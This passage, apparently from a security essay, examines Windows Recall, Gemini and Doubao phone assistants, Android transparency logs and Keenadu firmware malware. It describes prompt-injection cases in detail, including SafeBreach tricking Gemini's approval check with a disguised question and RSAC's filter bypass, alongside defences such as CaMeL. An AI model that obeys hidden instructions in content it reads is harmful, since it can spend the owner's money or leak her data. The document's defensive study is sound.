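Microsoft also wrote that the only information to leave the enclave is what the user requests while actively using Recall. If Hagenah is right, this is false when malware acts through AIXHost.exe after the owner signs in. She may have signed in to find one restaurant page, but the malware could copy a record of everything she did in the past three months. The enclave can confirm that she signed in, but it apparently can't tell whether a later request comes from her click or from the malware. So "authorized", in Microsoft's reply, seems to mean only that the owner recently signed in.

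The remaining protections are the time-out and the limits on repeated requests. Microsoft's spokesperson said these "limit the impact of malicious queries", which implies that malicious queries can get through. The time-out protects the rest of the history only if it ends the session before the malware has finished copying. Microsoft's post doesn't give the length of the time-out or the number of requests a program may make, so an outsider can't work out how much malware could copy. Hagenah's statement that his tool can take everything suggests that the limits aren't strict enough.

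The redesign still helps. In 2024 malware could copy one file at any time. Now it has to stay on the PC undetected until the owner signs in, which gives security software longer to find it. If "restricts" means only that the redesign made theft harder, Microsoft met its aim. But an owner who read in 2024 that the design restricted this kind of malware would reasonably have expected most of her history to stay locked even if malware was already on the PC when she signed in.

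An AI assistant that can run programs on the owner's PC normally does so under her account. If a hidden instruction in a web page hijacks the assistant, the assistant has the same access as Hagenah's tool. By Microsoft's reasoning, Recall's design would permit it to read whatever it can reach there after she signs in.

### Protecting data where it is used

Hagenah suggested two possible fixes in comments to CSO Online. The quick fix is to give AIXHost.exe the protections it lacks, which would block his particular method. The lasting fix is to draw the timeline inside a protected process, or to combine the snapshots for display without the raw data leaving the protected area. He expects somebody will find a way to take the snapshots as long as they reach, in readable form, a program that the owner's other software can interfere with.

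While the snapshots are encrypted, the trusted computing base is fairly small: the processor, the TPM, the hypervisor, the enclave's code and the sign-in system. Once AIXHost.exe has the decrypted snapshots, the base includes every program running under the owner's account, such as a free game she installed last week. Stronger encryption wouldn't change this, because an attacker can wait until the snapshots are decrypted. They also have to be protected while the owner is using them.

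According to Rambo, Apple's newer camera dot never passes through an ordinary program, which shows that this is possible for something small. A searchable timeline is far more complicated, and Hagenah admits that the lasting fix would take more work. Even with that fix, malware could capture the screen while the owner looked at a snapshot, but it would get only the restaurant page she had opened, and the rest of her history would stay encrypted.

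Some software makers keep their data out of Recall. The messaging app Signal marks its window with a flag normally meant for copyrighted films, which makes Recall skip it, and the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have similar workarounds, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted on SoylentNews. This protects the owner's messages regardless of what happens to AIXHost.exe, as well as the people who write to her, who never agreed to Recall.

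Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix by early October 2026. In late September, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* still reported that Microsoft says the feature works as designed. The number of people at risk is limited for now because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall as of April, according to GeekWire, and their owners still have to turn it on.

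IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11, Microsoft prova un altro Recall che non registra lo schermo* describes an experimental Microsoft app called Context Vault, which appeared on an unadvertised page of the Microsoft Store. Microsoft has neither announced the app nor promised to release it. Context Vault saves only the pages, files and screenshots that the owner chooses, so a thief would find less in it than in Recall. But its chat function uses the saved material to answer questions and draft text. The readable data therefore goes to an AI model as well as to a window, and a web page that the owner saved could contain instructions for that model.

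## Phone assistants that operate apps

Recall only stores what the owner has seen, but an assistant that operates apps also acts on what it sees, so a hidden instruction can cost the owner money as well as expose her private information. Google's Gemini began operating Android apps in March 2026, first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and later on Google's Pixel 10, starting with six apps for rides and food. If the owner asks for dinner from a nearby restaurant, for example, Gemini opens the delivery app on a virtual screen in the background, taps and scrolls through it as a person would, fills the cart and leaves the payment to her. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that the list of permitted apps had grown to 114 by 12 November, although Gemini can't yet operate some of them, such as Outlook, this way.

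### What Google promised and what enforces it

Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists the protections that should keep the owner in control. Some are built into Android, so they work whatever the model does. Gemini operates apps through a framework called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant must request a session for up to six named apps, Android shows the owner a permission dialog in response, and only one session can run at a time. Android Authority reports that the assistant also needs a special permission, which Android gives only to programs whose signing certificate is on a list in the operating system. Outsiders can inspect at least part of this, because the permission appears in Android's public source code, for example in Pal's *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission* (2025).

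Android also checks the apps that Gemini operates. Siddiqui found that each of the list's 114 entries pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit with the right name and icon doesn't qualify. Google sends this list from its servers and can change it at any time.

Google says it designed Gemini to require confirmation before buying anything, but it doesn't say what enforces this. Computer Control lets an assistant tap on an app's screen, and the operating system presumably can't tell a tap on "Place order" from any other tap. If so, the protection depends on Gemini recognising that it has reached a checkout. Gemini did recognise this when Siddiqui ordered food, and Singh (2026) also reports in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that Gemini leaves the final payment to the owner. But these were ordinary errands, and nobody was trying to make Gemini buy something without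 confirmation.

| Protection | What enforces it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each app | Android's dialog and session limits | In use; Singh had to approve each app |
| Settings switch for each app | Probably Android | Promised for "later this year"; in November Singh found no switch even for the whole feature |
| Confirmation before purchases | Apparently Gemini itself | In use |
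| Notification that the owner can't dismiss while Gemini works | Probably Android | In use, according to Google |
| History of which assistants used which apps | Android | Promised for "soon"; not yet out at the end of August |
| New safeguards against prompt injection | Google doesn't say | Google was still building them |

Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found only an empty "Agents" page for the activity history in a test version of Android. Google says the finished history will show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. The owner would be able to see that an assistant had used an app it had no reason to use, but not that it had sent her dinner to the wrong address. The notification looks the same whether the assistant is working for the owner or for somebody else.

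Gemini may also show the owner a plan before it starts. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells her to review and confirm this plan if needed. Her review can catch a misunderstanding, but the model writes the plan itself, before it reads the app's content.

### Why permissions don't stop a hijacked assistant

Suppose the owner has allowed Gemini to use her delivery app, and a restaurant's description contains an instruction to change the delivery address. If Gemini follows the instruction, the order goes to a stranger. Android's checks correctly find an approved assistant using an approved app in a session the owner started, so they don't stop it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into misusing its own authority.

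Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, distinguishes two kinds of damage. In data poisoning, the assistant does what the owner asked but with the attacker's details, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the owner's mother. In action poisoning, the assistant does something the owner didn't ask for. Android's session limits prevent some action poisoning, because a hijacked Gemini can't open the owner's banking app if the session covers only the delivery app. They don't stop it from changing an address inside the delivery app.

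It's also hard to list in advance which actions are dangerous. Even setting a timer can be, because Apple points out that a timer can have a label and that the model chooses the text. A hijacked assistant could store the attacker's instructions there. When the owner later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and could follow those instructions in a new conversation. Apple calls prompt injection an "active research area" and advises developers to begin with deterministic protections, which work the same way every time and are easier to audit.

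### A "yes" that the owner didn't understand

The security company SafeBreach showed in 2025 that an attack can make use of the owner's answer when the assistant asks her a question, so asking her is not always a remedy.

The company had already contributed to a study that demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents (summarised in Schneier on Security, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, 2025). One technique planted an instruction that took effect only when the owner later said something ordinary like "thanks". Google then added a check against this technique, and Gemini refused every time a SafeBreach researcher tried it again.

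SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a researcher got past Gemini's check that the owner had approved an action. By trial and error, he worked out that the check probably compared the owner's reply with Gemini's previous output, so a "yes" could open her smart windows only if Gemini had just asked whether to open them. He sent a message with hidden instructions that took effect when the owner had Gemini read out her notifications. Gemini then asked two questions. One was a request to approve the action, either in a language she didn't speak or in on-screen text that the voice skipped. The other was harmless, and she heard it clearly. When she said yes to the harmless question, the check matched her reply to the request and allowed the action.

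In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the attack opened windows, saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily reading of the owner's recent messages. SafeBreach doesn't give a success rate, and it sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. But Google treated the report as a high priority, which suggests that the attack was real.

SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated the attack by improving its content classifier, a type of guard model. SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the fix runs on Google's servers, so owners have nothing to install. They also cannot check whether it is still working. Owners can stop Gemini from reading notifications by using an Android setting described in Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*.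 This blocks attacks through notifications even if the classifier fails, but owners can no longer have their messages read to them while they drive.

### What a sound confirmation needs

SafeBreach's attack worked because the model worded the confirmation question, presented it and received the answer. A confirmation can withstand a hijacked model only if trusted code, a part of the operating system that the model can't influence, handles all three steps.

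Suppose the assistant requests a payment $a$, which consists of a payee, an account number and an amount. The trusted code has to do four things:

1. It intercepts every payment request, as a policy engine does.
2. It displays the account number and amount from the request itself. It doesn't use the model's description.
3. It takes the owner's answer through something the assistant can't operate, such as the fingerprint reader. An assistant that can tap the screen might otherwise press "Allow" on its own request.
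4. It carries out only the payment it displayed. For example, it can keep the hash $H(a)$ and refuse any payment $a'$ for which $H(a') \neq H(a)$. The assistant then can't change the account number after the owner has agreed.

The misunderstood "yes" fails at the second step. Recall's sign-in fails at the fourth because once the owner signs in to find one page, a program can read her whole history.

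Some of the text in a request may come from the attacker. For example, a payee could call itself "Refund, press yes to receive". The trusted code should therefore keep such text visibly separate from its own wording and show the owner whether she has paid this account before. If she is driving, it could read a fixed sentence aloud in her language, with the values from the request filled in.

Apple's system meets at least the first of these requirements for actions it rates as risky. Apps offer Siri named actions, such as deleting a photo. Before one runs, the system checks the type of action and the current state of the phone, and if it rates the risk as high, it prompts the owner for approval. If she declines, the action doesn't run. Apple doesn't give the thresholds in its talk, so an outsider can't predict when the prompt will appear. Prompting every time would be easier to check, but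 an owner who sees twenty dialogs a day will probably stop reading them.

The second step is much harder when an assistant works by tapping. The operating system can detect where Gemini is about to tap, but only the delivery app has the information that the tap will spend $38. Leaving the last tap to the owner is a sensible workaround, because the app's own checkout page shows her the real order. It works only if Gemini stops before that tap and she notices if the address has been changed. Apps could help by marking their payment buttons so that Android blocks an assistant's taps on them.

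### Filters against attackers who adapt

Google responded to the SafeBreach attack with a better filter. Apple also appears to filter the input and output of the small language model that runs on its devices. RSAC Research, the research lab of the company behind the RSA security conference, tested this filtering, and its paper *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that the lab's attack succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts.

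RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes a test of whether hidden instructions could make a model produce offensive sentences. For each attempt, the researchers randomly chose a task for the model, a Wikipedia paragraph and an offensive sentence. They disguised an instruction to produce the sentence so that the filters wouldn't recognise it, and hid it in the paragraph. The attempt succeeded if the model produced the sentence. With 100 attempts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and it applies only to prompts of the same kind.

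The test shows that outside text could take control of the model's output despite the filters. RSAC didn't measure how often an attacker could steal data or trigger an action in an app. It says an attacker might reach health data or family videos, but this depends on what each app lets the model do. Its estimate that 100,000 to 1 million people used vulnerable apps is very rough. RSAC worked backwards from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

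RSAC informed Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. RSAC doesn't report repeating the test afterwards, and Fox News notes that Apple hasn't publicly described every change. So the 76% figure applies to the earlier versions, and nobody outside Apple seems to have published one for the new versions.

Both RSAC and SafeBreach studied a defence and then designed an attack to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this systematically for twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would all benefit from defences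 that work.

A good score on a fixed list of attacks therefore says little about an attacker who can keep trying. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts is weak if attempts are free. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 messages does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that.

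### The Doubao assistant and its proposed replacement

Doubao Mobile Assistant, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, is built into the phone's system and operates apps through the screen, as Gemini does. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it from the outside and found several serious flaws.

Zou and colleagues tested a phone assistant that opened counterfeit copies of WeChat and Gmail because it relied on names and icons without checking signatures. When asked to look at a recent email, it followed a phishing link in the message, then copied the address into a browser when the link failed to open. It also forwarded a message containing a verification code without any warning. The researchers built a malicious app that drew a fake notice on the assistant's virtual screen, where the owner wouldn't see it, and the assistant pressed the button on it. The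 app first needed extensive permissions. Gemini also works on a virtual screen, but the researchers didn't test it.

Doubao had some working protections. It refused to delete emails or transfer money, and it did not use banking apps. But blanket refusals make an assistant less useful, and Doubao could still capture the screen and inject taps into other apps.

Zou and colleagues propose replacing this arrangement with a system called Aura. One assistant interprets the owner's request and makes a plan, but can't operate apps itself. Each app has its own assistant with limited rights, and a trusted component called the Agent Kernel controls all communication between them. It has four defences:

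- **Identity.** Every assistant has a signed card that names its developer and sets the most it may ever do. A counterfeit app has no valid card.
- **Input filtering.** The kernel removes sensitive data, marks outside text as untrusted and screens it for malicious instructions.
- **Memory and planning.** The kernel labels information by origin, and the planning assistant checks that its steps still serve the original request.
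- **Control of actions.** The kernel stops sensitive actions until it has checked them, blocks connections to unapproved internet addresses and keeps a record on the phone.

These defences differ in how far they depend on a model. Checking a signature or an internet address gives the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is, but marking text as untrusted works only if the model treats the marked text accordingly. The final check, on whether an action fits the owner's request, also uses a language model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. An optional faster mode lets repeated actions run before this check has finished. That might be acceptable for reading contacts, but a payment could go through before the check flags it.

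In the tests, Aura did much better than Doubao:

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Attacks that succeeded | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

Aura's designers ran this evaluation themselves, and the test conditions favoured their system. Doubao had to read real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone where mock apps responded through clean software interfaces. This difference alone could explain much of Aura's gain in speed and completed tasks.

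The security result also doesn't show that Aura resists prompt injection better than Doubao. Only 10 of the 45 "attacks" were prompt injections, and both versions of Doubao had already resisted all ten. (With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.) The improvement is worth having, but it came entirely from the other 35 tasks, which tested whether the assistant would refuse things like endorsing hate speech or leaking private information. In each of the three successes that Zou and colleagues describe in detail, a language model appears to have made the decisive judgement. The labels on information, which are the most promising part of the design for preventing prompt injection, were not tested separately.

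### Planning before reading the email

Such labels are central to CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL limits what any text from outside can do, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

Suppose the owner says, "Pay the invoice that Anna emailed me." Anna is her plumber, and the invoice is for $180. An attacker has sent an email in Anna's name with a different account number, plus an instruction to forward the owner's latest bank statement. An ordinary assistant reads the request and the email together and may follow both. CaMeL works as follows:

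1. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program: find Anna's email, extract the account number and amount, and pay that amount to that account.
2. A second model reads the email. It has no access to payments, messages or anything else, and can only return the account number and amount.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels every value with its origin. The account number gets the label "email".
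4. Before the payment, this software applies a fixed rule. It can pay an account that the owner has saved, but an account number that came from an email needs her approval.

The instruction to forward the bank statement fails because the program has no step for it, and no wording of the email can add one.

The false account number is harder to stop, since the program does need an account number from the email. The labels are there to catch it. If the software computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ keeps the labels of both:

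$$L(z) = L(x) \cup L(y)$$

The second model can reformat the account number or combine it with other text, but the label "email" stays on it. The payment goes through automatically only if the rule allows every label on the account number. Otherwise, trusted code can show the owner a prompt such as "Pay $180 to a new account ending 4471? The number came from an email." If she has paid Anna before, the new account gives her a good reason to call Anna before approving. She may still approve a first payment to the wrong account, because the labels don't show whose account it is.

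CaMeL also records who may read each value, so a rule can stop a bank statement from going to a stranger even when the program includes sending a message. Aura similarly labels anything from the web, another app or the clipboard as tainted, along with anything derived from it. A sensitive action can use tainted data only after the owner physically approves.

This is much stronger protection than a filter because it doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack. The trusted computing base is the software that runs the program and applies the rules, along with the system beneath it. An attacker can still look for bugs in that software or for a badly written rule. The design also doesn't protect the owner from false information. If she asks for a summary of her messages, the second model can still include a fake request from her manager, and she may carry it out herself. SafeBreach demonstrated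 this attack too.

CaMeL makes some tasks awkward or impossible. If the owner says "Do what Anna asks in her email", the first model can't plan the steps because they are in the email. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an assistant that handles payments. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules require approval too often, the owner will start approving without looking.

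The approach reduces performance more when an assistant works through screens. An assistant that operates an app normally looks at the screen before deciding where to tap, and the screen may contain the attacker's text. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out all the steps beforehand, with alternatives for whatever might appear. On a set of computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can also do more than in the email example. Misleading buttons can't add a step to the plan, but they can make the assistant choose the wrong alternative within it.

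Structured functions would avoid much of this difficulty. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes how developers can give assistants specific functions, and a payment function could pass Android an account number and an amount to label, check and display. Computer Control requires no new code from the app's developer, so it is easier to add apps to the list. But it gives Android only taps on a screen, so the rules have no account number to check.

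## Android's public record of released software

Android's limits on Gemini, such as per-app permissions, work only if the phone is running the Android that Google and the phone's maker meant to release. Android Verified Boot checks the system's signature when the phone starts, but it would also accept a malicious version that a thief or an employee had signed with the right key, or a special version that a court had ordered for one person's phone.

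### A backdoor with a valid signature

*Divide and conquer*, a February 2026 report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes malware called Keenadu in the official system software of Android tablets from several makers. Some tablets were sold with it, and others received it in an update.

The attackers hid the Keenadu malware in a library that every Android app uses. They changed the library's function for writing to the system log, adding a single call that decrypts and starts the malware. Android launches each app from a parent process called Zygote. Keenadu runs in Zygote, so a copy ends up in every app.

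Android normally prevents apps from reading one another's data, but this doesn't protect against Keenadu, which runs inside every app. Keenadu can also grant any permission to any app, so a permission dialog like Gemini's doesn't stop it. Its operators have mostly used it for ad fraud, but one module also sends them everything the owner searches for in Chrome.

Kaspersky traced the Keenadu malware after owners of Alldocube tablets complained about strange network traffic. Alldocube publishes its firmware, so Kaspersky could examine it without buying a tablet. The iPlay 50 mini Pro firmware of 18 August 2023 contained Keenadu, as did the later versions that Kaspersky found, including some that Alldocube released after admitting that one of its models had malware. Alldocube has since asked Kaspersky to check new versions, which were clean.

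All the infected versions had valid signatures. Breaking into the update server would not have been enough to produce them, because companies normally keep signing keys elsewhere. Kaspersky thinks the malware very probably got in while the firmware was being built. The malicious file was in the source code repository, in a folder for the chipmaker MediaTek, under the name of a component that MediaTek doesn't make. The tablet makers may have signed it without knowing it was there.

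Testing a new tablet for a few weeks would have done little to reveal the Keenadu malware, because its servers sent no modules for the first two and a half months. Kaspersky first counted 13,715 affected users. Markovic (2026), in *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices*, reports that the company counted more than 220,000 affected devices in the first ten months of 2026. Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* lists nearly 50 affected models, most of them cheap.

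Google said its Play Protect scanner protects owners from known versions of the malware and can disable infected apps, according to Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026). But Kaspersky said Android's own tools can't remove the infected library, and a tablet wouldn't start without it. The owner needs clean firmware from the maker.

### What Google records

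Google's remedy for the weakness of signatures is to list its releases in public transparency logs. The Pixel log dates from October 2021, according to The Hacker News, and two more followed in 2026:

| Log | What it covers | What each entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Complete system images for the Pixel 6 and later | The name of the build and a hash that covers the image |
| Google apps | Production apps released after 1 May 2026, including Google Play Services | The file's hash, the type of hash, the app's package name and its version number |
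| Mainline modules | Parts of Android that Google updates through its Play store | The same four items |

Google signs a release and adds it to the log in separate processes. A thief with the signing key can therefore produce a file that phones accept, but the file will be missing from the log unless the thief also breaks into the logging process. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". Google says that if a Google-signed app from after 1 May isn't in the log, the company did not intend to release it. Billy Lau, a Google security engineer, told Help Net Security that no single employee has enough access to publish a file without triggering checks (*Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*).

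A log of this kind would not have stopped Keenadu, because the infected versions were official releases and Alldocube would presumably have listed them like any others. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* says the company audits the code before it lists a Pixel release, which might catch a malicious component, but outsiders can't confirm how thorough those audits are. Kaspersky was able to expose Keenadu because anyone could download the firmware and take it apart, which a list of hashes alone would not have allowed.

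### How an owner checks her phone

Suppose an owner wants to check Google Play Services, which runs in the background on most Android phones. Google's instructions amount to this:

1. She turns on USB debugging in the phone's settings and connects the phone to a computer where she has installed Google's tools.
2. The computer gets a list of the app's files from the phone. In Google's example there are 11: a base file and ten additions, such as one for the owner's language.
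3. She copies the files to the computer, reads their package name and version number, and computes the hash of each file.
4. For each file, she writes the four items of a log entry into a text file.
5. Google's verification program checks whether each entry is in the log and reports success or failure.

The first version of the app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google closed it in the third quarter of 2026 and started a new one. Another Google tool runs the check on every installed app and writes "true" or "false" for each.

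Anyone with a computer and a phone that has Google's apps can check the phone against the log for free, but most owners won't, because they have never typed a command into a terminal. Google's instructions don't describe the phone checking the log automatically before it installs an update. In practice, the log protects most people only if a few others check their phones and warn them of any problems.

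A failed check on a recent Google app could be serious. Somebody may have signed a file that Google never released, or Google may have released a file without listing it. There are also innocent explanations. Google may have last updated the app before 1 May 2026, the entry may be in the closed log, or the owner may have left out the required line break at the end of her text file.

The bigger problem is that the owner gets the files from the phone she is checking. If malware controls Android, it can send the computer clean copies while running malicious ones. The quick check for Pixel phones has the same weakness, since it reads the build name and hash from the running system. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* offers that check as a way to get familiar with the idea, and directs anyone who wants the highest confidence to a different procedure.

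Google's *验证方法*, the Chinese version of the instructions, also describes that procedure. The owner downloads a complete system image to her computer, checks it there against the log, and then installs it on the phone. She doesn't have to trust anything the old system reported, because she has replaced it, but she still relies on the phone's hardware and on the code that installs the image.

Remote attestation is a less drastic way to check a phone. Google's documentation for Verified Boot, in a copy on GitLink, says the attestation can include a hash of the system. A hacked Android can't forge this unless the attacker also defeats the hardware or the startup code. GrapheneOS, a version of Android that outside developers have hardened against attack, has an app called Auditor that lets an owner use attestation to check one phone with another.

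### Who watches the logs

Outsiders need to confirm that Google hasn't rewritten its log or shown different versions to different people. Google says third parties continually check that the Pixel log only grows. It doesn't name them on its technical page, but according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an earlier network of volunteer witnesses followed Android's log, among others.

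The evidence that the two newer logs are independently witnessed is weaker. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a member of the team behind them, calls the record "independently witnessed". But in late November 2026, Google's instructions still said only that the company planned to connect the app log to a public witness network. According to transparency.dev, Google's witness team was also still preparing its first witness for regular use. Even once running, a witness run by Google would not be independent.

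davek's main reason for the logs is the targeted update, a special version that a court could secretly order a company to send to one person. He argues that full transparency makes covert distribution infeasible. That seems too strong for the app log, even with good witnesses. Google could comply with the order by adding the special version to the log, where it would be one entry among more than a million.

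The entry would also be hard to recognise. The 11 Play Services files on one phone all have the same package name and version number, and phones with other languages and screens need other files, so it is normal for many entries to share a name and version. A twelfth file made for one person would look like one of these. An outsider with only its hash could not tell what it did, and somebody would have to get the file from the target's phone to find out. The order would still leave a permanent trace, which may deter some governments. A special Pixel image would be harder to hide, because Google's claim covers images that anyone can download from its website, and a listed image that nobody could download would look suspicious.

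### What the logs leave out

Google's *Binary Transparency* describes tracing software to its source code "where available". Google doesn't publish the source code of apps such as Play Services, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare the results with the released versions. davek cites the messaging app Signal as an example that goes further, because anyone can rebuild its Android version from published source code.

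The logs also leave out much of what determines an assistant's behaviour. If an AI model is inside an app's file, the file's hash covers it. But Google's list of what it logs doesn't include models that phones download separately, or settings on its servers, such as which apps Gemini may operate or the classifier that blocked SafeBreach's attack. Google could change both of these settings without causing any check against the log to fail.

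The largest gap is on phones from other makers. The owner of a Samsung phone can check Google's apps and the modules that Google updates, but the Pixel log doesn't cover the rest of her system. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* also leaves out the modules that come with a new phone, on the grounds that the Pixel log already covers them, but that log covers only Pixels. Google encourages other makers to start their own logs and says it is working to include apps from outside developers.

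The owner of a tablet with Keenadu could therefore run Google's check on every Google app and find that they all pass. The apps would be genuine, and the backdoor would be in the library beneath them.

### Isolation from Android itself

Genuine software can still have a bug that lets an attacker take over Android's kernel. Google developed pKVM (protected Kernel-based Virtual Machine) to keep some data safe when that happens. It is a hypervisor, like the layer beneath Windows that protects Recall's enclave, and it runs programs in virtual machines, each with its own small operating system and memory. pKVM has more privilege than Android's kernel and controls which memory the kernel can reach. Once a protected virtual machine has started, the kernel can no longer read its memory. The kernel still controls when the virtual machine gets time on the processor, so an attacker who controls Android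 can stop a protected program from running.

Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* reports that pKVM earned Level 5 certification under SESIP, a standard for evaluating the security of connected devices. Dekra, a testing laboratory, evaluated pKVM under a scheme that the certification company TrustCB runs. Level 5 includes the most demanding vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations. To pass, a product must resist highly skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge and access.

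The certificate for Android's hypervisor, pKVM, is much better evidence than Microsoft gave for Recall, and outsiders can also read pKVM's source code. But the hypervisor only keeps the contents of a virtual machine separate from the rest of the phone.

If Google ran an assistant inside a protected virtual machine, a stranger's message could still hijack it. The assistant must be able to send data out to answer the owner's email, and a hijacked assistant could send her bank statement the same way, even with pKVM working perfectly. The certificate covers neither the model nor the rules about what it may send. Anything the assistant displays also has to reach the screen, and if ordinary Android software draws it there, an attacker who controls Android can read it, much as Hagenah's tool read Recall's snapshots.

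Google says Android is "now positioned" to run AI on very personal data in this way, but its announcement names no AI feature that already does so. An assistant like Gemini that operates other apps would be difficult to move completely into a virtual machine, because it needs to see and tap their screens. Google also says it will require other manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security operations, but doesn't say which operations or when.

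### Whom the checks serve

One of the infected Alldocube tablets was a model certified to play Netflix in high quality. To qualify, a tablet has to process video in a protected area where untrusted software can't copy it. The first firmware for this model was clean, but the later versions that Kaspersky initially examined all contained Keenadu. If the protected area worked as intended, it kept the film studios' videos from being copied even though the backdoor was in all of the owner's apps.

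People have argued for more than twenty years about whom such hardware should serve. In 1999, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies founded an alliance to put security chips in PCs that could attest to the software each PC was running. They called this trusted computing. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge (not the Anderson of the 1972 study), argued in his *Trusted Computing FAQ*, first published in 2002, that the plan would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. For example, a company could make its word processor encrypt documents so that only its own program, on an approved PC, could open them. Switching to a competitor would then be very expensive for customers.

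Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less hostile. In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), he accepted that isolated memory and protected storage could help owners. He objected to attestation because website operators could use it to turn away anyone whose software they didn't like. He proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who is physically at her computer make the chip attest to software of her choice, even if the computer is running something else. Malware couldn't use the override, so attestation would still reveal changes she hadn't made herself, but website operators could no longer use it to dictate what she runs.

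The industry did not adopt the override, and there are decent arguments against it. Any customer could fake the report that a bank receives. A scammer could persuade an owner by phone to use it, just as scammers already persuade people to install remote-control software. On a server, the override would defeat its own purpose because the "owner" is the company. If Apple could make its servers attest to software they weren't running, a phone could not verify what they were running. Schoen's argument works best when the machine's owner is also the person whose data is at stake, as with a phone.

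The dispute on Android is now about apps that won't run on some phones. An app can use a Google service called Play Integrity to check whether Google has certified the device it is on. Google hasn't certified GrapheneOS, so phones running it fail the standard test for certified devices, and some banking apps won't work on them. GrapheneOS keeps Verified Boot on and checks the system against its own developers' key, so these phones aren't open to tampering in the way many modified phones are.

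Banks have good reason to check whether a phone has been modified, because they often have to cover losses from fraud and can't inspect their customers' phones directly. If an owner has removed the system's restrictions, malware that gains the same access may be able to read the banking app's stored data or alter a payment before the app sends it. A bank that accepted every modified phone would also have trouble telling a careful owner from a thief with a stolen password.

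But a bank can make finer distinctions than Google does in its verdict. Android's hardware attestation includes the key that verified the operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes its keys so that app developers can accept them. A bank could accept GrapheneOS and still reject phones without working Verified Boot. It would have to maintain its own list of acceptable systems, which is more work than relying on Google's verdict.

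An infected phone can also get a passing verdict from Google. The verdict depends on whether Google has certified the device and whether the software is the maker's own, and Keenadu was part of the makers' own software. If Google had certified an infected model, a banking app could accept that phone and reject one running GrapheneOS.

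## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the set of servers that handle the harder requests to Apple's assistant. The owner's phone uses attestation to check these servers and sends them nothing until they pass. A bank can use attestation in the other direction, to check a customer's phone before it lets her log in.

Many everyday requests go to these servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested which features of macOS 15.4 used PCC. The Mac could proofread or rewrite a text by itself, but it used PCC to summarise the text, turn it into a table or suggest a reply to an email. macOS makes this choice without telling the owner, and it has no setting that keeps every request on the device. The Mac produced Mail's automatic previews without PCC, so the results don't support the paper's claim that switching on Apple's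 AI features sends all of an owner's emails to PCC.

A messaging service such as iMessage can encrypt messages so that the company never reads them. But an AI server has to hold the owner's request in readable form while the model works on the answer. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they can't yet handle large language models, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment that otherwise calls Apple's design exceptional.

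### Apple's five requirements

When Apple announced PCC in 2024, it set five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses the owner's data only to answer her request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technology enforces the promises, and people can analyse every component that the promises depend on.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even when they are repairing a fault.
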